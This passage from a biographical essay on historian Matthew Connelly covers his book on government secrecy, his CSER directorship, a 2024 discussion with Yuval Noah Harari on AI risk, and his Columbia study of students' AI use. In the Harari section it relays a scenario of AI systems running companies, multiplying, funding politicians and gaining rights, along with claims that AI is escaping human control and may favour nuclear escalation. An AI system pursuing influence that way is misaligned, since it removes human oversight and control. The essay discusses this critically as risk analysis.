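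He added that judges have since refused even to examine records the government calls secret. That is too strong, because judges can ask to see them in private and sometimes do. He also said the Air Force had defrauded the widows, but relatives who made that claim in court lost on appeal in 2005. The case still illustrates the problem well, because the report embarrassed the same people who decided it was too dangerous to release.

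Other cases are worse. Officials ran radiation experiments on children and the elderly and lied about them. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, proposed staging attacks on Americans as a pretext for invading Cuba. Kennedy's government did not carry out the plan, but Connelly notes that the president's brother later raised the idea of sinking a ship.

We cannot tell from such cases how often officials use secrecy this way, because historians write about scandals rather than the thousands of files that officials withheld out of habit. Connelly says that most secrets are banal. The reviewer for The Washington Independent Review of Books noted that the scandals in the book had all since come to light, which is some reassurance, though the widows' families waited about half a century.

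Check also thought the book neglected the system's internal safeguards, including the procedure for challenging a classification. He pointed out that the government is at a disadvantage in this debate because an official often cannot explain why something must stay secret without revealing it.

### Who could start a nuclear war?

For the chapter on the atomic bomb, Connelly's team used software to pick out the most sensitive declassified documents. The top three were a 1966 study of a nuclear test ban, a 1955 report on inspecting disarmament agreements and a 1961 congressional study of American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Their titles suggest they were mostly about policy, not bomb design. The software identified information that officials guard, which may not be the information that would help someone build a weapon.

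The NATO study did concern a serious danger. Members of Congress had found that American control over weapons on allied bases was weak, and their work led to electronic locks that required a code. The military resisted the locks.

Generals also had more authority than the public knew. Eisenhower feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor, so he gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the country came under attack. According to Connelly, Kennedy was alarmed when he took office, and the military denied having any such orders. Connelly told Glennon that the military lied to protect its power to start a nuclear war.

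Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977. Connelly repeated the story to Tumin, but described the number as one the president would read out to prove his identity. Blair meant the code that unlocked the missiles, which is a separate safeguard. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used eight zeros.

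If Blair was right, this secret kept civilian leaders from learning that a safeguard they had ordered did not work. In the preface to the book, published as *An Excerpt from Matthew Connelly's The Declassification Engine* (2023), Connelly writes that nothing is more dangerous, to itself or to others, than a nuclear superpower that does not answer to its own people. The launch codes are good evidence for part of that claim, because presidents and members of Congress need to know who can fire the weapons and whether the locks work. But they don't show that the public should have known everything, since publishing the code while it was in use would have released information that could help someone cause mass harm.

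Connelly also accuses the Pentagon of deliberately exaggerating Soviet strength in the 1950s to get more money. The Bulwark's reviewer gave a more innocent explanation, that analysts had very little evidence before spy planes and satellites, the Soviet Union made its bomber fleet look larger than it was, and frightened people guessed high. Both explanations can be partly true, and both involve bad forecasts that outsiders could not check.

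### Too many secrets to protect

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, treated almost everything about it as top secret. The American public knew nothing, but Soviet spies infiltrated it anyway. Connelly sees this as the start of a hyperinflation of secrecy that makes any one secret harder to keep. The Bulwark's reviewer concluded instead that the project had not been secret enough. But classifying more documents would have done little to stop the physicists who were spying for Moscow, since they needed the information for their work.

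The quarter of a million diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning gave to WikiLeaks are better evidence for Connelly's case against excessive secrecy. Most contained little that newspaper readers could not already have known. But some named people who had spoken confidentially to American diplomats, for example about human rights abuses in China. Connelly said on Fresh Air that some of those people had to flee for their lives. Their names were in the same collection as gossip, and tighter protection for a much smaller set of records might have kept them safe.

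Senior officials accept much of this. In May 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told senators that overclassification was itself a national security problem, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Spy Chief Reiterates 'Overclassification' Concerns* (2022). She had already written to two senators that flaws in the classification system made it harder to share intelligence in time.

But some leaks have other causes. Connelly's endnotes mention the theft of up to 34 terabytes of hacking tools and other data from the CIA. An internal report blamed the agency's own hackers for putting building weapons ahead of securing their systems. The tools were dangerous, and classifying less other information would not obviously have protected them.

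Connelly offered two explanations for the classified papers found in Biden's possession. One was that the government produces too many secrets to keep track of. The other was that powerful people enjoy having secrets, and that Biden might have had a milder form of Donald Trump's addiction to them. The volume of secrets could plausibly explain why a file was misplaced, but not why Trump refused to give files back. Trump said that he had declassified his papers, which a president has the power to do, but Connelly saw no evidence that he had, and the system requires a written record of each decision.

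In April 2023, after Jack Teixeira of the Massachusetts Air National Guard leaked documents on the chat service Discord, Connelly told Tumin that the FBI had acted as a gatekeeper by conducting the interviews used to judge people's loyalty, and that under J. Edgar Hoover it had refused to take women or Black people as agents. He thought this had helped produce a national security establishment prone to groupthink, and he wanted its members to be more representative of the country. That might improve decisions, but it would not by itself stop leaks.

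### Records that nobody keeps

Connelly had worried about the archives for years. In *State Secrecy, Archival Negligence, and the End of History*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he warned that future historians would struggle to prove anything at all. His favourite example is again the Joint Chiefs. He said on Fresh Air that in 1971 they realised the Freedom of Information Act might force them to release their meeting records, so they decided to destroy records going back decades and stop keeping them.

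Connelly is more troubled by the tens of thousands of e-mails that Hillary Clinton and her lawyers deleted as private than by the secrets in the ones she handed over. Trump tore up so many papers that two White House employees worked full-time taping them back together.

History Lab's study of the 1970s cables gives this part of the argument some support. It found that secret messages were much more likely than others to have lost their text. But archives have never kept everything, and Connelly told Glasberg that they preserve only 1 to 3 per cent of what the officials he studies produced. It therefore matters who chooses that small share and whether they read the records first. Connelly writes that overwhelmed archivists were recommending the deletion of hundreds of thousands of State Department records "sight unseen".

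Connelly says historians now have fewer records for the 1970s than for the 1940s. An anonymous LibraryThing reader, who reports working in declassification at the National Archives for 23 years, disliked much of the book, including its revival of old allegations about Pearl Harbor. But the reader thought the chapters on overclassification and lost records were its best, and wanted Congress to give the National Archives more legal power and more money.

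The Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on classification in March 2023. The witnesses listed in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023) included a former head of the government's oversight office and speakers from the Brennan Center and the libertarian Cato Institute. Another witness, Tom Blanton, directs the National Security Archive (2023), a private research group. In his statement, he and his co-authors described thirty years of almost flat budgets at the National Archives.

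*Rescuing History and Accountability from Secrecy*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's reply to Connelly's essay, accepted his warning but added that secrecy also does a more immediate harm. People cannot debate or vote on policies they do not know about, and opening the files thirty years later is too late to change that.

### Ranking secrets without exposing them

Connelly proposes using software to rank records by sensitivity. People would examine the most sensitive ones, and the government would release the rest much faster. He calls this risk management. Reviewers now go through forty-year-old military service records page by page in case one contains a bomb design, while dangerous manuals get out elsewhere. He argues that requiring a method to be foolproof would make it impractical.

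He and his colleagues took the idea to Washington. He said officials from the National Archives, the CIA and the State Department liked it but had no budget. They sent him to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The official there wanted algorithms that would classify information automatically, but had no interest in declassifying it. She said the return on investment would be too low, since even a perfect system could save only the $100 million or so that the government spent on declassification. Alexandra Acri Godfrey, a librarian who reviewed the book in 2024, quotes Connelly's response that the inability to put a dollar value on democratic accountability "was precisely the problem".

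On Fresh Air in January 2023, Connelly said the government was still doing no research in this area. The State Department had begun its trial with cables the previous October, though he was right that the effort was small. In his op-ed, he asked Congress to use its control of spending to make transparency a priority, because he no longer expected presidents to give up a power they enjoyed.

The Bulwark's reviewer would not trust ChatGPT or any similar program with life-and-death decisions about secrets. Connelly's plan leaves the hardest decisions to people, but the objection still applies to records that the software ranks as safe, because nobody would read them before release. It would therefore be a mistake to use the same threshold for releasing embassy gossip and weapons research.

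Ranking records by sensitivity is also risky. A spy could use the same program to find the most sensitive records, and a ranked list would be worth stealing. Outsiders could run similar software on public files to look for things reviewers missed. In his notes, Connelly cites a test from the 1960s, the Nth Country Experiment, in which young physicists without access to nuclear secrets designed a plausible bomb from published sources. This suggests that secrecy about design protects less than people assume, and that the harder part of building a bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium. But it also lends some support to the mosaic theory, since the physicists worked from scattered public facts.

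Under a 1998 law, the Department of Energy rechecked files for nuclear information that other agencies might have released by mistake. By 2006, the review had cost $3,313 for each page withdrawn, according to Connelly's notes. He thinks the money would do more good if reviewers first used software to work out where to look.

When the foundation's lawyers raised the danger of exposure, Connelly and his colleagues replied that they would show anything risky to responsible officials before publishing it, as newspaper editors have long done. He also wrote that citizens mostly need to know what kinds of things the government hides and why, rather than the details of particular secrets. Those rules are sensible for a university laboratory, but they do not bind anyone else who downloads the same documents and builds a similar program.

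## Directing the Cambridge centre and speaking about AI, 2023–2026

CSER (2023) announced on 15 May that Connelly would become its director in July. Martin Rees, the cosmologist who co-founded the centre, welcomed him as an eminent historian with years of policy experience, and expected him to give CSER's wide-ranging work "a major stimulus". Connelly had advised Senate committees on protecting national security information and testified before Congress on population policy. He had also consulted for the World Bank, which is a little surprising given what he has said about its part in India's sterilisation campaign.

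The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on large-scale risks, helped to pay for the directorship. In March 2023 it had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *University of Cambridge* (2023), a notice of a $1 million grant, the institute wrote that its support over the previous year had allowed CSER to fund the post for five years, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director of this calibre. It did not say how much of the grant was for the post. It also praised CSER's 24 publications in 2022, which other researchers produced before Connelly arrived.

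During Connelly's term, CSER's *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order* (2024) announced that Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, was joining the centre as a research fellow. He was the first person appointed to a distinguished fellowship programme at Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

Connelly held the five-year post for about eighteen months. On 9 September 2024, Columbia announced that he would be its Vice Dean for AI Initiatives for three years, and he left CSER in January 2025. CSER gives no reason for his departure, though the new job is an obvious explanation.

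S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae*. She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In 2026 she and her colleagues launched a free textbook on nuclear weapons. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she argued that citizens of democracies need to understand these weapons and should demand more transparency. Connelly makes a similar argument in *The Declassification Engine*.

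### Would a world war make every other risk worse?

Connelly discussed AI as an existential risk in February 2024, when he joined Harari on stage in Cambridge after a lecture. Gillian Tett, a *Financial Times* journalist and the provost of King's College, chaired the discussion. The transcript is machine-made, so small details of wording are uncertain.

In *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*, Harari named ecological collapse, AI and global war as three threats to human survival. He thought war was the key to the other two, because countries fighting one another would not find the money or the cooperation to deal with them. He suggested that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 might have been the start of a third world war. If so, he saw no chance of preventing an ecological or AI catastrophe while the war lasted.

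Connelly agreed that a global conflict would make these problems harder, but he doubted that every effect would be harmful. A war between the United States and China, he said, could do terrible damage to the environment. But he had just heard an estimate that even a blockade of Taiwan might cost the world about 10 per cent of its GDP, and he pointed out that the last real progress on climate change came during Covid, when the economy shrank. He expected such a war to make the problems with AI worse by speeding up military development, which he thought was already happening.

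He is right that a deep slump would cut emissions, but the effect on the climate would be tiny. Burning fossil fuels releases roughly 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Suppose that a war cut emissions by a tenth for five years:

warming avoided ≈ (0.10 × 37 × 5 ÷ 1,000) × 0.45°C ≈ 0.008°C

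That is less than a hundredth of a degree, and the Covid dip was smaller and mostly gone within a year. The example also doesn't address Harari's main worry, which was about cooperation. A war could lower emissions for a while and still wreck climate agreements and the trade in solar panels and batteries, most of which come from China.

Later in the evening, Harari gave a better example of one risk holding back another. He said that a third world war would almost surely have broken out in the 1950s or 1960s without nuclear weapons, though he added that humanity might still suffer for having created them. If he is right, abolishing the weapons in 1955 would have removed one danger and increased another. His claim can't be tested, and the loose control over American weapons that Connelly describes in his book suggests that luck also helped prevent a war.

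Connelly's point about military AI is more worrying. Amadae has since said that leaders facing a nuclear attack might have only about fifteen minutes to decide, and might fall back on AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. A war that hurried such systems into use could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war. But the Taiwan example complicates this argument, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. A blockade would leave governments wanting more military AI while developers had less hardware to build it with. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, but it probably depends on how long the blockade lasted.

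This uncertainty supports Connelly's advice to look at each interaction separately, which Harari largely accepted. He replied that existential threats constantly interact, that they may sometimes run counter to one another, and that this was a good reason to have a centre like CSER. He did not withdraw his claim that a world war would rule out dealing with the other threats. That claim seems too strong to test against any precedent, but the United States and the Soviet Union did work together to eradicate smallpox while aiming missiles at each other.

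### People who welcome a successor

Tett asked what could bring humanity together, short of an invasion from Mars. Harari answered that existential threats might, above all AI. He prefers to call it "alien intelligence" because he thinks it makes decisions radically differently from people and is escaping human control.

Connelly liked the phrase. It reminded him of Ronald Reagan, who once asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries would join forces against invaders from space. In Reagan's telling, Gorbachev had to agree. But Connelly saw a problem with uniting against AI, because some people seem to be welcoming the invaders. He mentioned accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and "dataism", Harari's name for a quasi-religious faith in the flow of data.

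These people reminded him of millenarian movements, which expect a better world to suddenly and completely replace the present one. Connelly, whose Hertog courses had covered apocalyptic movements, said that they look forward to an unveiling, the original meaning of "apocalypse". Some people who welcome AI also think it is "speciesist", or unfairly biased towards one's own species, to object to humanity giving way to something more advanced.

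Some people do think roughly this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not fear it. But many accelerationists simply want new medicines and economic growth sooner, and the comparison fits them badly. It also can't show that anyone is wrong, because a belief can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true, and AI developers, unlike most prophets, are building what they predict.

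Harari agreed with the comparison and found it alarming because someone who believes a perfect world is coming can justify doing horrendous things to reach it. He called the fantasy of a perfect world the most dangerous idea people have ever had.

The history in Fatal Misconception suggests that fear of disaster can lead people to justify coercion, even without a promise of paradise. Officials who forced people into sterilisation camps were trying to avert a catastrophe. People who warn about AI also sometimes sound apocalyptic. Harari had said in his lecture that AI might enslave or annihilate humanity within a few years. If the millenarian comparison is a reason to be suspicious of enthusiasts, it is also a reason to scrutinise the alarming forecasts.

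Harari made a more direct argument against welcoming AI as a successor when an audience member asked about animals' interests. He distinguished intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain and love. His worst case was a universe full of intelligence in which nobody feels anything. On this view, replacing humanity with unconscious machines would not be an evolutionary advance, because nothing would be left that could enjoy it. The argument depends on AI remaining unconscious, and Harari said nobody knows whether it will.

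Near the end of the evening, Connelly predicted that people in fifty years would find some of our moral assumptions badly wrong, just as people today reject the young Abraham Lincoln's racism and Gandhi's views on women. He concluded that people should be humble when they disagree. His argument gave the enthusiasts some unintended help, because anyone who takes it seriously needs a better reason to reject the charge of speciesism than that it sounds repellent now.

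### Explaining every war except the world wars

Tett had suggested that the balance of power during the Cold War kept the world fairly stable. Connelly replied that many historians would object, since the United States is full of refugees from wars that it fought or fuelled in those years. He accepted that war deaths had fallen as a share of the world's population, but he was wary of taking comfort from the statistics. He said political scientists sometimes tell him that they can explain 97 per cent of the variance across hundreds of wars, and he asks what use that is if the exceptions are the two world wars and perhaps a third.

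A made-up example shows how serious this could be. Suppose that 97 of 100 wars killed 10,000 people each, and the other three killed 20 million each. A theory that correctly explains the 97 smaller wars has a success rate of 97 per cent, but those wars account for only 970,000 of nearly 61 million deaths, or 1.6 per cent.

However, the objection depends on what the political scientists are trying to explain. If they want to know why wars break out, each war may count equally, and a model can do very well while missing the three that matter most. If they want to explain how many people die, almost all the variance comes from those three huge wars, so a model that missed them could not explain 97 per cent of it. Connelly's remark is therefore a good warning about the first kind of study but does not apply to the second.

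He said that this is where historians come in, but it isn't obvious that they can do better. They can study the causes of a world war in far more detail than a statistical model allows, but they have only two world wars to compare. The discussion moved on to the students before Harari could respond. Harari had already said that he could describe how fascism rose in the 1930s but could not explain why. Connelly's team had run into the problem of rare cases in "Predicting history", where the program missed most of the cables that historians later chose. Human extinction is harder still, because there are no past cases.

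An audience member asked what use Harari's speculation about the future was. Harari said he was a historian who used the past to map out possible futures, especially ones that people in Silicon Valley might overlook, so that others could prevent the worst of them. He did not try to predict what would happen. Connelly defended him, saying he had searched Harari's recent books for a description of an AI insurrection and had not found one, because much of their content is about how the present came about.

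This was a generous defence, but people who want to prevent an AI takeover need some idea of how it would happen. Harari did describe one route that evening. American law already treats companies as legal persons, and he imagined AI systems running companies without any human involvement. Such companies could multiply into the millions, donate to politicians and use their influence to gain more rights. The scenario may be unlikely, but a legislature could act on it, for example by requiring a responsible human at the head of every company. Harari put more faith in new institutions that could respond to dangers as they appeared than in rules written to anticipate them.

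Connelly does not appear to have published an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or to have taken a position on technical alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His remark to Glasberg about secrecy in AI research is closer to his expertise. It implies that outsiders should be able to learn more about what companies are building, though he did not say which details would be too dangerous to release.

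### A history of the end of the world

When CSER appointed him, Connelly was writing a book about "the history of the end of the world". It covers how big institutions have predicted and prepared for the most catastrophic threats. He has taught a course with the same title. The book has apparently not come out. CSER still described it as unfinished after he had left, and his Columbia University profile, *Connelly, Matthew*, which gives office hours for spring 2026, does not list it among his publications.

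The question has two parts because an institution can predict well but prepare badly, as Washington did before Pearl Harbor, or act energetically on a bad forecast, as the population planners did.

It will also be hard to tell which institutions got it right, because successful preparation removes the evidence that it was necessary. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent years repairing software that could not handle the new date. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger had been exaggerated. Historians can sometimes make progress by comparing places that prepared with places that did not, as Connelly did with countries' fertility policies, but they cannot do that for a threat that would hit the whole world at once. Many of the relevant plans are probably also still secret.

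### AI in the classroom

Since Connelly returned to New York, his public comments on AI have mostly been about universities. Columbia University's *Arts and Sciences Announces Two New Faculty Leadership Roles in AI* (2024) gave him responsibility for developing new courses with the engineering school and a part in the university's discussions of AI policy. It emphasised concerns about AI companies training their models on academic work, and called for universities to find their own ways to profit from their scholarship. This is slightly at odds with Connelly's other work, since History Lab makes its archive freely available. But most of those documents are government records, which differ from a professor's articles in both ownership and purpose. Connelly is now also a special adviser in the university president's office.

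In a 2025 seminar, Connelly's students used chatbots to search thousands of government documents for hidden connections between American political figures and historical events. He told Craig (*Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom*, 2026) that the abilities of AI astonish him, and so do its "outrageous errors". In his view, it can lead to discoveries but also to bad scholarship.

Asking a chatbot for hidden connections is especially risky. Among 500 people there are 124,750 possible pairs, so a chatbot that wrongly linked one pair in a thousand would produce about 125 false connections. Some would look more exciting than the real ones. Students can use the results safely if they check each one against the documents, which takes much longer than asking the chatbot.

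Connelly also leads a study of how first-year students use AI in Columbia's compulsory writing course. It began in spring 2025 with surveys, focus groups and trials of new teaching methods. *Exploring AI's Role in Higher Education* (Wang, 2025) reports an early finding that he described at a workshop that March. Students disliked feeling that they had become "the secretary of AI", whose job was to help it improve.

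By August 2026 he had more detail, and told Craig that students almost never hand in an essay written entirely by a chatbot. They more often use one to come up with ideas, find sources or correct their prose, and when short of time they may ask it to summarise a book they haven't read. Many students worry about how this affects their learning, and many are choosing to use AI less in their coursework. The surveys are anonymous, which should encourage honesty, but students may still be reluctant to admit to the most serious cheating.

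The teaching experiments have been less encouraging. Columbia University's *A research program on the ethics and effectiveness of using generative AI* states that attempts to reduce students' use of AI were "apparently ineffective". This is compatible with what Connelly told Craig, because if students everywhere cut back for their own reasons, AI use would fall no more in classes with the new teaching methods than in the others. The trials were only "quasi-randomized", so the groups may have differed from the start, and the researchers had not released full results by August.

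Connelly has become openly sceptical of claims that AI improves learning. *HEat Index, Issue 95* (2026), from the blog of the software company Evisions, discussed an interview with *Inside Higher Ed* in which he worried that students were losing the ability to think for themselves. "It's like they're eating the seed grain," he said. Evisions took him to mean that students who let AI do their thinking never develop the judgement they need to check its answers. It also agreed with him that sellers of educational technology have often been wrong and should have to prove their claims.

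The fear is reasonable, but his study has not yet tested it directly. Surveys can measure how often students use chatbots and how they feel about it, but not whether they are becoming worse at thinking. The researchers planned to start in autumn 2026 on a computer analysis of a large collection of student essays, to find out whether AI makes students' language more uniform and whether teachers have unintentionally been giving higher marks to standardised prose.
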